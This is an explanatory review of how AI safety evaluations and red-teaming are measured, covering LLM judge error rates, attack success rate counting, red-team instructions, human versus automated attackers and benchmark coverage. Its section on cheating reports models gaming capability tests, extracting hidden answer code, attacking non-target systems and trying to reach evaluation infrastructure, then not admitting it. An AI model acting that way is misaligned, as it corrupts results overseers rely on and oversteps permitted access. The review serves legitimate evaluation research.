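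A map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer each part, and combines the results. Gringras traced 150 such runs and found signs of answer options in half of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the parts. Those calls were answering open questions, and the last call had to match their answers to options that their inputs had left out.

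To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every call for 200 questions. That recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, about two-thirds for DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop in most models, though restoring them also changed the prompt in other ways. Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will see the lower scores, but those scores are weak evidence that the scaffold makes a model's values or judgement worse.

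The effect also differed widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, because Opus lost 16.8 points while Llama 4 gained 18.8.

In Gringras's study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The gap is partly because "safe" means something different on each benchmark. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on one combined score.

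Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in the design, since Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the test software and one of the models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding holds, but subtler advantages for Opus are harder to rule out. The scaffolds were also simple, and none of the benchmarks covers weapons, hacking or deception. It is unknown whether tests for those dangers depend as much on format.

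### How often automatic judges are wrong

An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keywords to decide whether a model had refused. When Gringras used a model as the judge instead, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be artefacts, overstated or in the wrong direction. For example, an apparent fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6.

A second model agreed with the new judge on 94.7% of the verdicts that Gringras compared. But two models can make the same mistakes, so comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels is a better check. Human labels are imperfect too, because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

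Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each came with a fixed judge so that researchers could compare results across studies. HarmBench checked its judge against 600 human-labelled examples. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested that judge and three others on 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. The best judge, WildGuard, missed 2% of the harmful responses, while HarmBench's missed 12% and ShieldGemma missed 50%. The four judges wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless responses.

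Eiras and colleagues then had a model rewrite the responses as stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten responses the same labels, but HarmBench's judge now missed 36% of the harmful ones. When they instead put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on ordinary text, missed every harmful one, the worst result of any judge. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one changes the miss rate by 2 percentage points, but both changes are too large to come from one or two cases.

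Attacks can also distort a model's output, even when nobody is trying to fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on the output of common attacks and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. These were hard cases, because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

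Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided this selection by labelling all 1,040 responses to one attack, GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 48 times, according to the human labels. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges on the same responses. The table gives results for four of them, with totals calculated from the errors reported in the paper.

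| Judge | Responses flagged | Correctly flagged | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench's judge | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

Most of the responses OpenAI Moderation flagged were harmless, and it missed most of the harmful ones, but these errors nearly cancelled out, so its attack success rate of 5.6% was close to the human figure of 4.6%. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless responses, but these made up almost a third of everything it flagged because successful attacks were rare. A judge that is accurate enough for a poorly protected model may therefore be too inaccurate for a well-protected one.

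The errors also affected comparisons between models. People found that GCG succeeded about equally often against Llama-2 and Llama-3 (4.2% and 5.0%). OpenAI Moderation gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. HarmBench's judge reversed the order, with 4.4% and 1.9%, though that difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Larger differences are safer to rely on. All eight judges rated a second attack, which disables the model's internal mechanism for refusing, as far more effective than GCG, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

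Some of the disagreement is about what "harmful" means. If a model agrees to write fake news but produces a story too absurd to fool anyone, it has complied with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. Wan and colleagues counted compliance with requests about weapons as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, but required a plausible harmful effect for fake news. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used compliance as the criterion throughout. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues' own labels came from one person, whom they don't treat as infallible.

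The cutoff for counting a response as a success also affects the result. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 LLM judges would apply the definition of harm they were given. The judges were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition or the context conflicted with their existing tendencies. Judges are also better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Testers therefore need to check a judge against human labels on the kind of output they plan to score, using their own definition of harm.

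### One system, many attack success rates

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on how many attempts each request gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the rate with *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*:

| Attempts per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

The last row comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The reported success rates were 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG generated only one, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

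Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 without any attack. They sent it a set of unaltered harmful requests, 50 times each, using a setting that makes its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack should at least outperform repeating the unaltered request.

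Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-100 rate requires knowing how the risk is spread across requests. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the single-attempt rate is 1%, as in the table, but the best-of-100 rate is also 1%. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, settings with more randomness left the average single-attempt rate mostly unchanged but gave more requests a small chance of success, so the best-of-many rate rose.

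Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If those errors are independent, testers who count an attack as successful when any of 100 attempts is flagged will report a success rate of about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judge's false alarms accounted for much of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request.

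Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. To check this, testers have to state what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about, what resources the attacker has and how they combine repeated attempts. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-attempt rate fails this condition at any sample size.

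The second condition, *measurement validity*, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate. It fails if the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. In one set of prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break them in only 1 case out of 10. It can also fail because of the judge. If the true success rate is α, the rate that testers should expect to observe is

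expected rate = *t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses, so the observed rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the observed rate is 60%. The systems are equally safe, but one looks 14 points worse. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

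Their conditions rest mainly on argument, backed by worked cases and a few experiments. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the diagnosis qualitative because it doesn't quantify how much evidence is missing. The conditions don't apply to red-teaming that only aims to find examples of harmful behaviour, where one real success proves that a weakness exists.

The right counting rule depends on whether the user can keep trying and recognise a useful answer, as it does for repeated attempts at a capability test.

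### When the model cheats

Capability tests can also record a false success when a model completes a task by breaking the task's rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. In AISI's hacking tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the test software for the answer. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability.

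AISI used another model to search the transcripts for cheating. That monitor misses some cases, so its counts are lower bounds. Asking the models was unreliable because they didn't always admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI also has people read transcripts for the results it publishes. It believes undetected cheating hasn't inflated those results, but it can't guarantee this.

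Once testers have found the cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% (four out of seven) if testers discard those attempts. If the model had been unable to cheat, it would have scored between 40% and 70%, depending on how many of the three tasks it cheated on it could have solved properly.

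METR (2026) faced this choice when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The same test runs gave three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
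| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's under the standard scoring rule. If cheating counts as success, its time horizon is more than twenty times as long, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

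The standard rule is the most defensible of the three for a cautious claim about what the model has shown it can do, because finding the answer in a test's hidden files is no evidence that a model could do the same job where no such files exist. But the rule may understate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have solved the task without it. That matters when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous capability. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Any cheating that testers miss counts as success under all three rules, so even the lowest figure can be too high.

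Cheating can also be a finding in its own right. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Recording the run only as a failed task would hide that attempt, which was the most important thing the model did.

METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, but based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

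## Which red-team arrangements find more failures?

A scoring rule can only count failures among the outputs that attackers manage to provoke. Those outputs depend on what the organisers tell the attackers, who the attackers are, how long they keep trying and whether they use software. A large controlled experiment has tested the effect of instructions. The evidence on people, pay and time is much weaker, because it comes mostly from exercises that differed in several ways at once.

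### What the organisers ask for

In a 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Five concern the text: how narrowly it specifies the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, whether it defines harm, and what it allows attackers to do. The other eight concern the set-up: the attackers' expertise, their role, the system they attack, how the results are evaluated, the reporting format, the limits on time or queries, whether people work at the same time, and what they receive for taking part.

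The organisers of one exercise asked crowdworkers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named and defined specific kinds of harm. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Instructions for people often forbid certain actions, such as deleting data, whereas those for AI attackers often state that no ethical limits apply. Two exercises testing the same system for the same harm may therefore give attackers instructions with almost nothing in common.

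To find out how much this matters, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. A language model rewrote each text for three types of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them by trial and error against each of five models that anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Technical failures reduced this to 20,812. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

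In their experiment, Feffer and colleagues controlled the type of harm and the level of detail. They did not control the instructions' length, examples or definitions, but recorded them afterwards, so the results for those three properties are observational.

| Property of the instructions | How the study handled it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Manipulated | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |
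| Length | Only annotated | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Examples | Only annotated | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | Only annotated | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

The averages for level of detail hide different patterns for the three types of harm:

| Type of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Any loss of autonomy: 19.2% | Loss of copyright: 18.9% | Copying a long passage from a named novel: 15.3% |
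| Physical | Any physical harm: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Making a named poison: 12.5% |
| Psychological | Any psychological harm: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | A named method of self-harm: 22.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but the most detailed ones worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail focuses the search, which lowers success if developers have heavily guarded the named target. That explanation fits the results for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models. Attacks for physical harm succeeded against it 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with either of the narrower kinds.

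But each type of harm had only one intermediate and one specific version. Copying a novel is a different request from taking away someone's freedom to decide, so the table mixes the effect of detail with the effect of the harm chosen. A broad instruction also leaves the attacker free to ask for something mild. An organiser worried about poisons learns more from the 5% than from the 13.9%, even though the broad instructions produced more failures. The experiment is good evidence that results depend on how organisers name the harm, but weak evidence that broad instructions are better.

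### Why the result for examples is shaky

Examples had the largest raw effect, at 7.3 percentage points, and they are easy to add. But only two of the five original texts (Anthropic's and AISI's) contain examples, and only two (Meta's and AISI's) define harm. Each comparison is therefore of two texts with three, and the texts differ in many other ways.

If each text contributed about equally to the averages, the published rates imply that attacks based on Anthropic's text succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. This gap alone makes examples look helpful and definitions look harmful. Anthropic's text encourages creativity and open questions, while Meta's asks for offensive language and limits messages to 30 words. That limit may have remained after the rewriting and made the attacker less effective. Five texts are too few to tell which of these features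 made the difference.

When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading AI model as the attacker, the effects of detail and length remained clear. The effects of examples and definitions were not statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182) when the analysis allowed for other differences between the five texts. Both became highly significant without this adjustment, but the estimated effect of examples could then include the effects of anything else that sets Anthropic's and AISI's texts apart.

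Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones had the highest rate after adjustment for the other properties. When the leading model was the only target, length had no significant effect. Feffer and colleagues suggest that medium-length instructions did worst because they restrict the attacker without helping much, while short ones leave the attacker free and long ones provide plenty of material. In one set of examples, a short instruction led to an attack that stated its task directly, and a long one led to an attack with an elaborate professional excuse. These examples suggest that instructions change the attacks themselves, but a few selected cases can't establish why.

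The 20,812 attacks also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the 100 attacks from each set of instructions share its wording, and each combination of text, harm and detail has only one rewritten version. The statistical analysis allows for differences between the five texts, the three harms and the five targets, but not for peculiarities of the 45 rewrites, so it probably overstates how certain the effects of length and detail are. Several rewrites of each combination would have helped more than additional attacks.

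### Instructions compared with the choice of model

The four properties explain about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeds. Adding the target model, the original text and the type of harm raises this to about 10%. Most of the variation comes from other factors, such as the wording of the individual attack.

Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of instructions with that of the choice of target model. A difference of one standard deviation between target models multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and the same difference between types of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, the first would raise it to about 21% and the second to about 20%. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

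That conclusion depends on which models are compared. The five targets were all fairly easy to attack. When Feffer and colleagues added the leading model, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, which means that a typical difference between models changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 5.7. A drop of that size would reduce a 17% success rate to between 3% and 4%. Instructions can therefore make two similar models harder to compare, but in this experiment they mattered far less than whether a model was weakly or well protected.

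No people took part in the experiment. An AI attacker may produce variations of an example, whereas a person may be inspired by it or fixate on it. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace studies with people. The success rates also come from a single judge. The experiment does support the modest recommendation to publish the instructions with the results, or at least to describe them along the thirteen dimensions if the text is too dangerous to release.

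OpenAI often gives outside testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). More structured tests may specify the area, the threat model and the reporting format. This division is sensible, but it comes from experience rather than from a trial comparing the two kinds of instruction.

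The background of the people who design the tests also affects how they approach red-teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. The practitioners saw red-teaming as either exploration or classification, depending on their discipline. A failure that fits no category is presumably welcome to someone who is exploring, but may be a nuisance to someone who wants labelled data. Interviews can show how such choices arise, but not which approach finds more failures.

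### Who attacks, for how long and for what reward

Expertise, time and pay tend to vary together. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, time ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. KAIST paid $38 for a session of less than an hour to people who had experienced certain stereotypes in Korea. Gray Swan's instructions came from a study that paid security professionals $2,000 for ten hours. The professionals also attacked a different kind of system, so comparing the two studies can't show what expertise adds. Feffer and colleagues held expertise and time fixed in their own experiment, which used software, so pay didn't apply.

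Companies rely on experts mainly because some outputs are hard for anyone else to assess. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that they needed specialists in several operations because neither they nor an AI judge could tell how dangerous an output was. OpenAI also matches its testers to the product. It prioritized areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and experience of misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need more knowledge to judge the output of more capable models.

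This is a good argument for having experts evaluate the results, but a weaker one for having them do the attacking, since a person can be good at one and poor at the other. A fair test would give experts and crowdworkers the same target, time and reward, and have the same specialists assess what both groups found.

Others want to recruit from the public. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three exercises built on this idea. In the first, 457 adults living in the United States tried to make three AI systems give harmful food advice, produce faulty travel plans or reveal film spoilers. In the second, a team chosen from the first exercise's 30 highest scorers attacked office software at a conference. The third, run with Singapore's government, tested for bias across nine countries and their languages.

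Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own team may be too uniform and too attached to the company's categories of harm. They present the exercises as evidence that public red-teaming works and can grow. The exercises show that organisers can recruit and run such teams, but no in-house team attacked the same systems, so they can't show whether a diverse public team finds more or different failures. The first two exercises also can't show whether meeting in person helps, because the conference team had different targets and consisted of people who had already done well online.

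Experience with testing in different languages is also mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well. They were less sure about languages with little training data, and they note that the meaning of "harm" may vary by culture. A team that translates English attacks would miss harms that English speakers don't recognise.

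### What persistence adds

*IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper on training models to prioritize some instructions over others, provides the clearest evidence about human effort. In the study, 127 remote workers in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini, a more robust version of it, and the robust version with a monitor that checked its output. The workers could refine their attacks as they went.

| Target | Average attempts per task | Tasks where an attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
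|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Robust version | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Robust version with monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People who kept trying broke the robust version in about one task out of nine, though a tester who tried each task once would have concluded that it was almost unbreakable. They made 60% more attempts per task than against the original, partly because the robust version was harder to break, so the share of broken tasks understates the improvement. That share fell by a factor of about three, while the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of nearly four. Readers can't correct for this if an exercise reports only the share of broken tasks.

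The bounty for each combination of target and task type was usually $510, with 17 people assigned to each combination. Since the reward hardly varied, the results don't show how much it contributed to the attackers' persistence. Organisers could find out by randomly assigning attackers to receive either a flat fee or a prize for each success. A prize for each success might also encourage people to repeat a trick that works, while a prize for each new weakness would encourage them to look for others.

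A much larger dataset comes from Crucible, a public website where people attack AI systems to extract protected information or make them break their rules. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

Users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, while those who failed spent a median of 42 minutes. Users solve easy challenges quickly and spend longer on hard ones without solving them, so these times don't show that shorter sessions work better. To learn what a second hour adds, organisers would have to assign time limits at random, or at least plot how many new failures testers find in each successive hour.

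Averages across attempts are also misleading when a few people make a large share of them. One user made 37,698 attempts, nearly 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. Two in five users never solved anything. A small team drawn from these users could do very well or very badly depending on who was in it.

More hours of human red-teaming mean more exposure to disturbing material. Attackers have to imagine harming people and then read what the model produces, and both Ahmad and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm. Automation reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to check the output. Feffer and colleagues came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the results of their automated attacks.

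### People and software on the same targets

Mulla and colleagues also compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible. When users scripted at least some of their attacks on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Automation did better on most individual challenges, so the gap isn't only due to script writers picking easier ones.

However, users chose their own method. Those who wrote scripts to attack the AI system probably knew more about such systems than the average user and were probably more determined. Either trait would raise their success rate even if the script itself didn't help.

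The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to the problem. They had no direct record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then helped sort the less obvious cases. A visitor who tried three prompts and left therefore counts as a manual failure, and part of automation's measured advantage may come from persistence. A better comparison would match users on skill and number of attempts, or ask the same people to attack some challenges by hand and others with a script.

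Of the 347 automated pairs, 160 were purely automated and 187 combined scripts with manual work by the user. The success rate was 76.9% for the purely automated pairs and 63.1% for the mixed ones. The mixed group may contain more of the hard cases, because a user who gets stuck by hand may turn to a script, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that human involvement makes automation worse. Mulla and colleagues recommend using people for strategy and software for thorough exploration.

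On some challenges that call for creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were often about five times as fast as successful automated ones. Mulla and colleagues timed everyone from the first attempt to the solution, including breaks, so someone who tried a few prompts, spent an evening writing a script and then solved the challenge in a minute would appear slow. The figure also leaves out everyone who failed, so it doesn't show that a manual attacker is the faster choice for an organiser with a deadline.

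Researchers comparing red-team methods must decide what to hold equal. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that gave an automated method and a team of three AI safety experts the same number of queries and the same scoring rubric. This is a fair test of how well each side uses a query, but software can send thousands of queries while a person is thinking about one, so a comparison at equal cost or equal time could turn out differently. Equal cost is the more useful condition for a company choosing how to spend its budget, and it would have to include the labour of building the software and checking its output.

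### More successes or more kinds of failure

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know how many different weaknesses it has. Finding the same one 500 times helps to show how easy it is to exploit but reveals nothing else to fix. If an attacker's chance of hitting weakness *i* on any attempt is *pᵢ*, and attempts are independent, the expected number of distinct weaknesses found after *n* attempts is

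Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*]

An attacker with a higher success rate can still find fewer distinct weaknesses. Suppose a program succeeds in 10% of its attempts, always through the same weakness, while a group of people succeeds in 5%, spread evenly over five weaknesses. After 100 attempts each, the program will have about 10 successes and the people about 5. But the program will have found one weakness, and the people will on average have found 5 × (1 − 0.99^100), or about 3.2.

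The Crucible figures don't show which case is more common. By rough calculation, manual users had about 3,000 successes and automated users about 240, counting each challenge once for each user who solved it. There were only 30 challenges, so most of these successes were on challenges that another user had already solved. Two users may also have solved the same challenge through different weaknesses, but the success rate doesn't record which weakness each user exploited. The success rates in *IH-Challenge* and in Feffer and colleagues' experiment have the same limitation.

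To measure the variety of failures, researchers would first need to decide when two failures are the same. Attacks with different wording may exploit the same flaw, and the same wording may work on two models for different reasons. One practical test is to fix the model against one attack and check whether the other still works. Sorting successful attacks by topic or wording takes less work, but it may count variations on one trick as separate discoveries.

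Practitioners' experience suggests that people are good at noticing unfamiliar kinds of failure. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that requests an image-reading model usually refused as text often worked when placed in an image. Another product's weakness was an outdated video component unrelated to the AI model. An attack program that only sends prompts to a model could not look for such a weakness.

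These cases show that people can make such discoveries, but they don't show that automated search would have missed them all. Companies also tend to report memorable finds, without saying how many hours of fruitless probing came before each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's attack software, PyRIT, helped them find serious weaknesses faster and cover more risks, but they also leave out a needed comparison, a count of what the team found with and without it.

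Microsoft and OpenAI now both combine manual and automated testing. In one Microsoft test for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. The repetition showed how often the model produced stereotyped images. In open-ended tests of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, human testers found gaps in areas such as misinformation and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many variations of the testers' prompts and used those to check its protections repeatedly.

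In that sequence, people find new kinds of failure, and software varies their prompts to measure how far each one extends. It is the most plausible arrangement for an organiser who wants both variety and numbers. Ahmad and colleagues add that it gets more out of expensive human testing, because the prompts can be reused. However, if the testers never thought of a certain kind of user or harm, even thousands of variations on their prompts are unlikely to reveal it. Neither company's account compares the sequence with spending the same money on people or software alone.

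## Which kinds of harm do the tests miss?

Organisers usually sort a list of harms into categories, write prompts for each category and count how many categories they have tested. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the "coverage score" is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the attacks got a result. Even a full score may miss harms, depending on who wrote the list and how little it takes to count a category as covered.

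The benchmark AIR 2024 uses a much longer list, drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIR 2024's designers checked three earlier benchmarks against this list. The most comprehensive covered 71% of the list's third-level categories. Gaps in the earlier benchmarks included discrimination against protected groups. But nobody has a complete list of harms to check AIR 2024 against, and because its own list comes from existing rules, it will tend to omit harms that no regulator or company has thought to forbid.

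Harms that the tests miss do occur. A list of harmful text requests would not include GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, and OpenAI wrote its test for attacks on forbidden targets only after the Hugging Face break-in.

Tests can also miss harms within a category they cover. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as planning an operation and role-playing a story. A tester who writes only role-play prompts can count the category as covered without checking whether the model helps with planning. AIR 2024 tests only single exchanges, so it can't detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation, however many categories it has.

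### What existing tests cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched titles and abstracts from major AI conferences and preprint archives for "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "bias" or "red-teaming", and removed irrelevant papers by hand. They stopped when they found no new patterns in further benchmarks.

| What the benchmark looks for | Number of benchmarks |
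|---|---|
| Known risks, using predefined tests | 170 |
| New examples of known kinds of risk | 33 |
| Problems known from other research but rarely treated as safety issues | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 |

This imbalance is partly due to what the review covers. A fixed set of questions mostly tests for harms its designers already had in mind. People looking for unfamiliar harms are more likely to run a red-team exercise, and the review can't show how well those exercises work. Of the two exceptions, one had language models write the tests and the other had several models interact. Together they found unexpected results, such as behaviour that gets worse as models get larger, and herd behaviour among models.

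Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) came with a statement of which risks they leave out. For 166 (79%), a pass-or-fail rate was the main or only measure. On such a benchmark, a model that produces ten insults scores the same as one that produces ten recipes for poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled justification for the levels. These percentages are less certain than they look because the review stopped when no new patterns appeared, a method suited to finding the main types of problem rather than measuring how common each one is.

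In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open text datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024. They started with 44 datasets they knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested online, and found the last 49 by following references. They decided against a keyword search because it would return thousands of results and still miss datasets that never mention "safety".

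Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English. One uses machine translation to cover 106 languages, and the other 143 together cover 31. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. About half are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. A model that passes several recent tests may therefore have been tested on some of the same prompts more than once.

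Röttger and colleagues asked Twitter and Reddit users for suggestions, so they may have missed datasets in other languages, but probably not enough to overturn the finding about English. Their review ends before the agent tests of 2026.

### Benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes what developers of the most powerful models should assess. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the code and looked for them in 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). An AI model labelled the questions, and its labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597. A question could count towards more than one capability or tendency.

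| Capability or tendency | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucinating (presenting false information as fact) | 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
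| Automating AI research | 0 |

The zeros are credible but unsurprising, since nobody designed these benchmarks to test whether a model can escape control. The choice of benchmarks also made gaps more likely. Prandi and colleagues started from tests that five leading developers had cited in public documents, but left out the coding benchmarks and SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The figure of 17 questions is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly those companies test for biological risks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, many of them confidential. Their narrower conclusion, that these public benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance on their own, is well supported.

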